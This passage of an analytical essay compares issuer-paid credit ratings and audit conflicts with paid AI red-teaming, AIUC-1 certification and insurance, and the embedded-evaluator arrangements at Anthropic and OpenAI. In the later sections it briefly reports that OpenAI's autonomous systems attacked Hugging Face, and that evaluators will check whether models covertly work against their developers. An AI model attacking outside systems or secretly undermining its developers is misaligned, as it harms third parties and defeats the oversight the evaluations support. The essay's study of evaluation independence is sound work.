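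The ratings rose and became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, where Fitch had a small market share, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years. Where Fitch's share was large, they were only 2.2 times as likely. A ratio of one would mean that the ratings did not separate risky companies from safe ones.

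The result is open to challenge because Fitch may have gained the most market share in industries whose ratings would have changed anyway. Becker and Milbourn checked for this in several ways, including predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share alone. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) revisited the question because such differences between industries are hard to rule out. Issuers paid all three agencies, so Becker and Milbourn's study is about competition for the client's money, not a change of payer.

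Egan-Jones, a smaller rival that charged investors rather than issuers, seems to have had the opposite effect. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, compared S&P's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. The sample contained 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011, according to CFA Institute's digest of the paper, *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014).

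After Egan-Jones arrived, S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in a company's estimated risk of default. Investors also reacted more strongly when S&P downgraded a company, which suggests they learned more from its decisions. The improvement seemed to occur only where Egan-Jones had given a lower rating than S&P. The more likely explanation is that public disagreement made an overly generous rating embarrassing. If S&P had merely been copying useful information, it should have responded to higher ratings as well.

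Egan-Jones did not choose the companies it rated at random, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. But S&P's ratings improved even though issuers paid for them throughout. A deployer's chosen red team might likewise work harder if it expected a customer or insurer to commission a second test of the same agent and compare the results. Another firm competing for the deployer's business would not create the same pressure.

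### Investors who pay have preferences too

When investors rather than the issuer pay for a rating, they still have an interest in the result. Some investors profit if a bond's price rises and others if it falls, and both may care more about their own position than about the rating's accuracy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that on at least three occasions, Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst of Egan-Jones, learned which way a client had bet.

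The rules that made ratings compulsory create another conflict. An insurer must hold more capital against a bond with a poor rating, so it wants high-return bonds with good ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher returns, as if to meet this demand. The same could happen in AI security if a regulator let banks buy only agents that had passed a red-team test. A bank eager to buy a particular agent might then want an easy test as much as the seller did.

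Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared corporate bond ratings from Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with those of three issuer-paid agencies, and found that neither way of paying was clearly better. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones, and its accuracy was similar or lower. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and was less likely to downgrade a bond by several steps at once.

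These results do not contradict the study of S&P's switch in 1974, because S&P and Egan-Jones differ in much more than who pays them. S&P is far larger and receives private information from issuers. A change of payer could make an agency stricter and still leave it less accurate than a better-equipped rival.

### How honest raters can produce a biased rating

A client can gain by choosing among honest opinions, as the earlier example of a borderline flaw showed. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) built a theory of ratings shopping on this idea and summarised it in a column for CEPR, a network of economists. In their theory, each agency gives its best estimate of an asset's value, and the estimates are right on average. The issuer sees them all and decides which to publish. If it publishes only the highest, the public rating will be too high on average.

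The size of this bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. If their ratings follow a bell curve around the correct one, the highest of three will be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. This is trivial for a simple bond, where the standard deviation might be a tenth of a step on the rating scale, but for a complex product it might be two steps, and the published rating would be about 1.7 steps too high on average.

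Skreta and Veldkamp argue that an issuer of simple assets will normally publish every rating, because the agencies nearly agree and several similar opinions reassure investors and raise the price. When an asset is complex enough, the issuer gains more from hiding the worst rating than from this reassurance, so it shops for ratings. It may then prefer to sell even more complex assets, because they produce a wider range of ratings to choose from. This could explain why the agencies charged issuers for decades before ratings became inflated in the 2000s.

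Shopping for ratings is harder with ordinary corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn point out that Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. The agencies can do this because companies publish detailed accounts. An issuer of CDOs could prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding the information the agency needed.

Some evidence suggests that issuers took advantage of this. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Shopping would produce this pattern if the issuers of those tranches had consulted other agencies and hidden the ratings they were offered. The data contain only published ratings, so they cannot show how many issuers did this.

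Complexity can also make an agency's own conflict of interest worse, because when several ratings for a bond are defensible, the agency can choose the one that the client prefers. Skreta and Veldkamp therefore warn that pressure on agencies and issuers' shopping for ratings can each cause bias, and that a reform that deals with only one is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Three honest tests of one AI agent

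Suppose the retailer with the refund agent hires three red teams. The agent has one serious flaw, and each team has a 50% chance of finding it. The teams are honest, work independently and report everything they find.

If the retailer had hired one team and published its report, the report would have missed the flaw half the time. With three reports, the retailer can publish the cleanest. That report will mention the flaw only if all three teams found it, which happens 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so it will omit the flaw 87.5% of the time. If the retailer had published all three reports, readers would have missed the flaw only when every team did, or 12.5% of the time.

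Three-quarters of the time, at least one team finds the flaw and at least one misses it. The retailer then knows about the flaw and can still publish a report that omits it. It may well repair the flaw, and the extra testing will then have made its customers safer, but they can't tell from the report whether it did.

The effect of shopping depends on how hard the flaw is to find:

| Chance that one team finds the flaw | Flaw omitted: one test, published | Flaw omitted: three tests, cleanest published | Flaw omitted: three tests, all published |
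|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% | 73% |

Shopping around matters most for flaws that some competent teams would find and others would miss. Nearly every team finds an obvious flaw, so the retailer can rarely get a report that omits it. Any single report will probably omit a very obscure flaw, so shopping around makes little difference. AI agents probably have many flaws between these extremes, because the same attack can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

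The example exaggerates the problem if the teams aren't independent. Three firms that use the same library of attacks will tend to miss the same flaws. In the extreme case where they always find or miss the flaw together, the cleanest report omits it 50% of the time, just as a single test would. But a client could also shop for a clean report with only one firm, by asking it to run the same test three times and publish the best run.

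Shopping for a clean report is also expensive. A retailer that pays $30,000 for each test must spend an extra $60,000 to have three reports to choose from, which makes sense only if a clean report is worth a lot to it. Nobody appears to have counted how often AI deployers do this. A company may commission several tests simply to find more flaws, so what it publishes is better evidence of its motive than the number of tests.

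### Where the comparison with AI testing breaks down

Researchers could study bias in ratings because they had a record of defaults. That record is imperfect, since defaults are rare and agencies first rate many bonds 10 or 20 years before the money is due. Becker and Milbourn describe the resulting feedback on ratings as slow and imprecise. Still, anyone can compare a thousand AAA bonds with a thousand BBB bonds and see which group defaulted more.

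AI security testing has no equivalent. Most reports are private, and scales and scope vary between testers. A deployer may never discover an attack, or may choose not to disclose it. The agent may also have changed since the test. And a breach requires an attacker, so a badly flawed agent that nobody attacks will look secure.

Repairs also make it harder to judge a red team. If the team finds a dangerous flaw and the client fixes it, there may never be a breach, and the team's warning can look exaggerated. Even with a complete public list of breaches, a researcher would need to know what the team found and what the client repaired to judge the team fairly.

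The sizes of the effects therefore don't carry over to AI security testing. A red-team report has no equivalent of a fifth of a rating category, and a 26% reduction in downgrades is little help in estimating how many flaws a paid tester would leave out. A rating is also a forecast, whereas a red team that finds a flaw can usually demonstrate the attack. That makes it hard for the client to deny that the flaw exists, though they can still dispute how serious it is.

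The clients' motives also differ. Issuers nearly always want a high rating because it reduces their interest payments, so the ratings evidence is more relevant to deployers that buy a report to show someone else than to those that test for their own use.

Shopping carries over to AI security testing more easily, because it requires only that honest testers sometimes disagree and that the client controls which reports are published. Deployers may find it easier to shop when outsiders can't test the system. A public chatbot is a little like a corporate bond. If the law and the company's terms allow, an uninvited tester can examine at least part of it and may contradict the published report. An agent that works inside a company's network is more like a CDO, because outsiders can't test it without the company's help.

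## Whether reputation, liability or insurance keeps a paid tester honest

Rating agencies and auditors have long argued that their reputations keep them honest, even though the companies they assess pay them. Clients pay for a well-known firm's report because other people believe it, so by this argument a firm that lost its credibility would lose all its business, and no single client is worth a false report. The same argument would apply to an AI red team, but only if the team has a lot of other business to lose and a fair chance of getting caught.

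### What the models of reputation assume

*Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) presents a theoretical model in which reputation is enough to keep credit ratings sound. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) finds that reputation is enough only if a large share of an agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once accurate ratings have earned it a good enough reputation, it inflates ratings every time to collect the fees.

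As evidence for their model, Mathis and colleagues point out that the three main credit rating agencies gave AAA ratings to a growing share of subprime mortgage securities over eight years, other things being equal. Overoptimistic forecasts of house prices could have produced the same trend. If the model is right, a security firm that mostly tests banks' networks has more reason to be careful with an AI report than a start-up that sells only AI red teaming.

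*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models the chance that a rating agency is caught inflating a rating. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency's analysis is usually right about which. The agency's reputation suffers if an investment it rated highly defaults. Suppose the analysis is right 90% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time. If the agency concludes that an investment is bad but rates it good, the chance of a default is 18% (0.9 × 0.2). In a boom, when perhaps 5% of bad investments default, the chance falls to 4.5%.

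The model also predicts more ratings inflation when a client is large or returns often, and when more investors take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these trusting investors may be fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investment turns out. A security team that files a SOC 2 report without reading it is in a similar position.

A rating agency in this model gets paid only if the issuer accepts the rating. A red team that charges a fixed fee for its time doesn't have that incentive to give a favorable result, but it may still want next year's contract. Piccolo and Shapiro (2022) argue in *Credit Ratings and Market Information* that trading in credit risk makes rating agencies more accurate because market prices help reveal their errors. The security of a company's refund agent has no market price, so a red team's errors would have to be found some other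 way, such as through a second test of a sample of reports.

### When softening a report pays

In a hypothetical example, an AI red-team firm makes $100,000 a year in profit from one client. If that continued indefinitely, it would be worth $1 million today at a 10% discount rate ($100,000 ÷ 0.10). The firm has found a serious flaw and thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, so reporting the flaw honestly has an expected cost of $300,000. If the firm plays down the flaw and is exposed, it will lose $10 million in damages and other business.

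If softening the report earns the firm $300,000 and exposure would cost it $10 million, softening is profitable on average when the chance of exposure is below 3% ($300,000 ÷ $10 million). At 2%, the expected cost is $200,000, so the firm ends up $100,000 better off than if it had been honest. At 5%, the expected cost is $500,000, so it ends up $200,000 worse off.

Three things have to happen before anyone exposes the firm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an attacker uses the flaw, a 50% chance that the client then works out what happened, and a 20% chance that someone checks the old report and sees that the firm played the flaw down. The chance of exposure is then 2%. If investigators checked the old report half the time, it would be 5%, and the firm would do better to be honest.

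Other changes to the example move the threshold itself:

| Change to the example | Softening pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 3% |
| A harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by only 10 points | 1% |
| The client will leave after three years anyway | 0.7% |
| The client yields $300,000 a year | 9% |
| The $10 million loss comes ten years later | 8% |
| Exposure costs only $1 million | 30% |
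| The firm would lose 20 such clients together, because one software vendor referred them all | 60% |

The threshold also depends on the size of the firm. The $10 million loss equals the value of ten such clients. If exposure would cost a firm all its clients, a firm with 100 such clients has $100 million to lose and a threshold of 0.3%, while a firm with two has a threshold of 15%. This may be why the studies of financial audits found little sign that big firms favoured their large clients.

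All of this assumes that exposure drives clients away. If clients mainly want an easy report and their customers rarely read it, a firm known for leniency might lose little business or even gain some. The threat of exposure also does little to correct bias that the tester doesn't notice, because someone who sincerely believes a borderline flaw is minor won't expect to be punished for saying so.

### Arthur Andersen

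Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 staff and revenue of $9.3 billion in 2001. Enron, a Houston energy company, paid it $52 million in 2000, including $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. That was less than 0.6% of Andersen's revenue, so a firm protecting its reputation should have been willing to lose Enron as a client.

In February 2001, senior partners at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to. One of them noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised on accounting standards, had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen removed him from Enron matters after Enron complained. Enron went bankrupt that December. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm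 of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then little of the firm was left.

Andersen therefore suffered about the worst loss of reputation a firm can, and the prospect hadn't deterred it. One likely reason is that the people making the decisions had different interests from the firm's. Enron was a huge client for the Houston office and the partner in charge of the audit, while partners around the world shared the risk. Andersen had also survived earlier scandals. In 2001 it paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management and agreed to pay $110 million to settle a lawsuit over Sunbeam, another client. Its partners may have expected another bad audit to cost about as much.

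One firm's collapse can't show how often reputation works, because nobody hears about the cases where fear of ruin kept auditors honest. But it suggests asking who inside a testing firm gains from keeping a client. If a red team's lead tester earns a bonus for renewals, the firm's total revenue is a poor measure of the pressure on that person.

### What S&P and Moody's paid

The two largest credit rating agencies survived the scandal over their ratings of mortgage products before the financial crisis. S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia, and Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million in a similar settlement in January 2017. Neither admitted breaking the law. S&P, whose business depends on its credibility, had earlier argued in court that its public promises of objectivity were "puffery", meaning sales talk not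 to be relied on. The judge rejected this defence.

These were large sums, but the delay made them much weaker as penalties. Moody's made about $750 million in net profit in 2006. At a 10% discount rate, $864 million paid ten years later is equivalent to about $333 million at the start, less than half of that year's profit. This doesn't prove that inflating ratings was profitable, because mortgage products brought in only part of the profit, and the agencies also paid for other lawsuits and lost business when the market collapsed.

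Both agencies also kept most of their customers, because many investors still needed ratings and had few other agencies to choose from. Herpfer and Maturana found that bias in corporate loan ratings stayed roughly the same until 2016, which suggests that S&P's settlement did not change behaviour much. Their data end before the Moody's settlement.

### How testing contracts weaken the threat

A contract can remove much of a tester's legal risk. Security testing firms commonly cap their liability at the fee for the job, or at the fees for the past year, and exclude indirect losses such as lost sales. Suppose damages make up half of the $10 million loss in the earlier example, and the contract caps them at a $50,000 fee. Exposure would then cost the tester $5.05 million, and softening the report would be profitable if the chance of exposure were below about 6%, instead of 3%.

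Many contracts also state that only the client may rely on the report. If a bank loses $2 million after trusting a tester's letter, this clause makes it hard to recover the money from the tester. Courts limit such claims too. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for carelessness to a lender that had relied on their audit, because otherwise accountants could owe unlimited sums to an unlimited number of readers. The court still allowed claims of fraud, but it is hard to prove that a generous severity rating was fraudulent. The client could sue, but may have wanted the generous rating.

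A client's insurer has more reason to sue. After paying a claim, it can often take over the client's right to sue whoever caused the loss. In 2018 two insurers, Lexington and Beazley, sued Trustwave for $30 million they had paid out over the Heartland card breach. That was more than nine years after Heartland announced the breach, so a partner at a testing firm could easily retire before an insurer sues.

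There are good reasons to cap a tester's liability. A tester paid $30,000 can't sensibly guarantee a client against a $50 million breach, and without a cap it would charge far more or turn down risky systems. A bank that needs more protection could ask for a reliance letter, in which the tester accepts responsibility to that bank up to a stated sum. The tester could then lose money if the bank relied on a careless report, and the bank could infer something about the tester's confidence from the letter's price.

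### AIUC-1 and who does each job

Insurance is another way to make a tester pay for mistakes, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to sell it together with certification. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. They include Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society.

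AIUC described how certification works in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The roles are as follows:

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC, with advice from a consortium of security executives |
| Choose and pay the auditor | The client, from firms that AIUC has accredited |
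| Assess the client's controls each year | The accredited auditor |
| Attack the agent every three months | AIUC |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC, after reviewing the auditor's material |
| Sell the insurance | AIUC, with outside insurers behind it |

A certified company can also help shape the standard. The accounting firm KPMG announced that one of its agents had earned the certificate after independent testing, and that the firm would join the consortium, which has more than 250 members.

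The standard suits the refund agent well, and AIUC's filing uses an unauthorised refund as its example. The auditor would look for evidence that the agent can use only approved tools, that refunds have a limit, and that the company logs the agent's actions. A tester would then try to make the agent do things it shouldn't. These checks go well beyond what SOC 2 requires. But some requirements are optional, including ways for staff to intervene when an agent misbehaves, so two certified agents may have met different requirements.

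Cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser objected that AIUC-1 did not define "AI agent", which left clients to decide what to certify, including which tools and data. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser (2026) therefore advises buyers to check that the certificate covers the agent they will use. In July AIUC proposed a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, roughly software that pursues a goal someone else has set and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. It also argued that an assessment should cover the whole system, including its tools, memory and permissions. If AIUC holds its own clients to that, a retailer couldn't get its refund agent certified by testing only the chat window.

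The auditors compete for clients' business, as SOC 2 accountants do. Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited, says the process takes most clients four to eight weeks. AIUC's own staff first identify gaps in the client's controls and help fix them. AIUC later tests the agent and decides whether to issue the certificate, so it may be judging its own advice. Sensiba, an accounting firm, received provisional accreditation while it completed an audit under observation, and announced full accreditation in November 2026. The observation is a check on the auditor's work, but AIUC sets the standard for passing and needs auditors to expand its business.

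### The AICPA partnership

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with AIUC. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because AIUC-1 adds attacks on the agent, which SOC 2 doesn't require. It also puts the AICPA's name beside a start-up's certificate. The AICPA's independence rules and peer review apply to accountants, and it is less clear whether they cover AIUC's tests or its decision to issue a certificate. Six months earlier, the AICPA's ethics staff had warned accountants about business ties with vendors that prepare clients for SOC 2. AIUC is a different kind of vendor, but it also prepares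 clients for an examination.

### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

The security researcher Zack Korman argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step because it writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this to issuer-paid credit ratings. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance corrects the problem, because AIUC would bear losses on a badly tested agent. The podcast episode *AIUC-1*, with co-founder Rajiv Dattani, describes this as giving the tester "skin in the game".

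How much AIUC would lose depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), citing media reports, describes AIUC as an underwriting agent, not a licensed insurer. AIUC chooses which AI agents to cover and sets the price, but an insurance company issues the policy and pays the claims. Beazley, which was among the insurers that sued Trustwave, is reportedly one of the insurers AIUC works with. AIUC earns a commission on premiums and perhaps another if claims are low. Mindgard sells AI red teaming and competes with AIUC for some of the same budgets, so AIUC's contracts with its insurers would be better evidence.

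Suppose AIUC makes $80,000 a year in profit from certifying and insuring an agent, and passing the agent despite a known flaw adds a 2% chance of a $5 million claim. If AIUC had to pay that claim, the expected cost would be $100,000, more than the profit, so it would do better to fail the agent. If another insurer pays the claim and AIUC loses only a $200,000 commission, the expected cost is $4,000, and AIUC can expect to gain $76,000 by passing the agent. These figures are invented. The reply from AIUC's founders depends on the real figures, which they have not published.

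The insurer's reaction could matter more than the lost commission. If an insurer decided that AIUC's testing was poor, it could end the partnership, and AIUC would have no policies to sell until it found another insurer. This threat could keep AIUC honest if the insurer reads the test results and compares them with claims, rather than trusting the certificate as the funds did when they bought loans without asking whether the ratings were biased.

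Mindgard notes that clients can also get the certificate without buying the insurance. If the agent then fails, AIUC risks its reputation but faces no insurance claim. A customer relying on AIUC's financial stake should therefore ask whether the agent is insured, and for how much. Coverager reported that the policies cover losses of up to $50 million. The AI company holds the policy, so a customer harmed by the agent gets paid only if it has a valid claim against that company and the policy covers that kind of harm.

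Claims data could eventually show whether certified agents cause fewer losses, but they will take time to accumulate. The first policy backed by AIUC-1, for the voice AI company ElevenLabs, went live only in February 2026, according to AgentInsured's *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone*. AIUC does not appear to have published any claims figures. If 4% of uncertified agents led to a claim each year and certification halved that rate, a study would need to follow about 1,100 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, and their agents might have caused fewer losses anyway.

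Other insurers are wary of AI. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked American regulators to let them limit their liability for AI claims, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global, the rating agency's parent company. This creates demand for specialists such as AIUC, but also means few insurers have experience pricing these risks.

### Insurers that inspected boilers

AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, carry out car crash tests. The article also credits insurers with developing crash-test standards and safety tests for electrical appliances. American car insurers, which benefit from safer cars, still fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which publishes crash-test ratings. The institute doesn't depend on a fee from the carmaker it is rating, whereas AIUC's clients pay for their own certification.

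Hartford Steam Boiler is a closer precedent. Engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded it in 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed more than a thousand people. The company inspected the boilers it insured and paid if they exploded. The factory owner paid for both the inspections and the insurance, which created a conflict of interest, but an inspector who overlooked a crack to please the owner exposed his own employer to a claim. For much of its history, the company spent more on inspections than on claims.

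The arrangement worked partly because boiler explosions are obvious and investigators can often find the cause in the wreckage. An AI agent can leak data or pay small fraudulent refunds for months before anyone notices, and nobody can file a claim for a loss they haven't noticed. The company could also learn from thousands of similar boilers. The software behind an agent may change several times a year, so past failures may be less useful for predicting new ones.

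Boilers also tend to explode one at a time, whereas many AI agents run on the same few models, so one new attack could work against hundreds of them in the same week. If 200 insured companies each claimed $5 million, the insurers would owe $1 billion. In its filing, AIUC urges financial regulators to track such shared dependencies and warns that relying on a few testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". The same could happen with AIUC-1, because if AIUC's tests miss an attack, they may miss it in every agent AIUC has certified.

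## Whether refusing payment makes a tester independent: evaluators inside AI companies

Some evaluators of AI models address the conflict of interest by refusing the client's money. This is more direct than insurance, which leaves the client paying and tries to make someone else share the cost of a missed flaw. In autumn 2026, several of these evaluators agreed to become embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, with access to internal systems. They have published more of their terms than commercial red teams usually do, so outsiders can see what an evaluator still needs from a company that doesn't pay it.

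### The White House accord and its deadline

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's autonomous systems had recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that nobody could have caught this by testing the finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and reacts to warning signs, which outsiders can't see if they can only chat with the model.

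On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord gave no dates, and Schellman's chief executive complained that it left other gaps, such as what counts as independence.

On 3 December, the White House published dates for AI companies' voluntary safety pledges, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

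A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm of its choice for a narrow test whose results no outsider ever reads. It is also unclear whether an evaluator that refuses payment counts as "hired". OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling the accord, and at least one of its four assessors is unpaid. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, calls the whole approach self-policing. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, who tend to see companies at their worst, but the published deadlines would not stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor.

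### A paid evaluator with other business

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. It said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of consulting firm Accenture, would red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

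Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but said that neither exists yet.

Accenture's ties to Anthropic go beyond the fee. According to Anthropic's announcement of their expanded partnership, Accenture makes Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, available to tens of thousands of its developers, and the two companies sell a joint service that helps large businesses adopt it. Stanciuc describes Accenture as the tool's largest user. TechInformed reported that Accenture had agreed a similar deal with OpenAI eight days earlier, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and an alarming report about a leading model could make those businesses hesitate to do so.

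If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. That is well below the usual limits on fees from one client. But Faculty is a small part of Accenture, and its managers could depend heavily on Anthropic even if their parent company doesn't, just as Arthur Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron.

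### Unpaid evaluators at the same companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has a different arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic has no veto over the conclusions they publish. METR is funded by donations. TechFeed reported that it accepts free model access and usage from frontier companies, but no money.

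OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

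In the table, "undisclosed" means that no public statement of the term appears to exist.

| Evaluator, and who chose it | Who pays | Access | Redactions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture's Faculty, chosen by Anthropic | Anthropic | Meant to be comparable to an employee's; details unsettled in September | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| METR, chosen by Anthropic | Donors; free use of models | Employee-like, for six people | In METR's November assessment, Anthropic could remove non-public information | Risk assessments, with no company veto over conclusions |
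| Apollo Research, chosen by OpenAI | Undisclosed | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and staff | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports |
| Goodfire, chosen by OpenAI | Undisclosed | Internal workings of models during training | OpenAI may remove confidential information | Some findings as the work proceeds; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
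| METR, chosen by OpenAI | Donors; free use of models | Saved versions, outputs and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI may remove confidential information | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce, chosen by OpenAI | No payment to Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information | One report, covering released models only |

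In every case the company chose its evaluator, and it keeps that advantage even if the evaluator refuses a fee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must also approve the individual staff members, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible reasons to reject someone, but a company could also use them to keep out a researcher it found difficult.

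Goodfire is the hardest of the six to classify. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which is fine if OpenAI mainly wants help fixing its models. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that has just turned down that much money may be hard to intimidate, but it may also know that OpenAI could make another offer.

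The arrangements allow two rough comparisons. Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR, and has promised both something close to an employee's access. If both examined the same models and Accenture's reports were consistently milder, the fee or the wider business relationship would be a plausible cause, although the two teams also differ in skill and outlook. METR takes no fee from Anthropic or OpenAI but has broader access at Anthropic. If its OpenAI reports contain many more questions that it couldn't answer, payment can't explain the difference.

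### What an unpaid evaluator still needs

Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while hoping for better terms for the second assessment.

Future access can be worth more to an evaluator than a fee. Suppose a nonprofit raises $20 million a year from donors who want it to study the newest models, and would raise $5 million less if a leading AI company shut it out. If a harsh report makes exclusion 30 percentage points more likely, the expected cost is $1.5 million a year. The red-team firm in the earlier example risked only $100,000 a year in profit from a client. These figures are invented, and a nonprofit's staff can't keep donations for themselves as a firm's partners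 might keep profits. But if the company shut it out, the staff would lose work they care about, and perhaps their jobs.

An evaluator that takes no money usually still needs the company to cover its computing costs, because large models are expensive to run. If the company limits this budget, the evaluator can't repeat an attack as often and is less likely to find one that works only occasionally. Accepting free computing doesn't seem improper, but readers need to know how much the evaluator received and whether it asked for more.

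The evaluators also had limited bargaining power. Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's, and in November it accepted what it called "scoped rules of access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Both describe their agreements as pilots. An evaluator can reasonably decide that partial access is better than none, but a company can exploit this by offering each evaluator a little less than it wanted.

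NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that several safety researchers accused OpenAI of breaking Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could deter employees from sharing bad news, even if OpenAI never refuses a request.

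Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but he was also OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

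### The dispute over publication

Both companies were negotiating for control over evaluators' reports while promising to let evaluators work freely, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Two people who knew about the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought strict control until at least 5 October. One of these people said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

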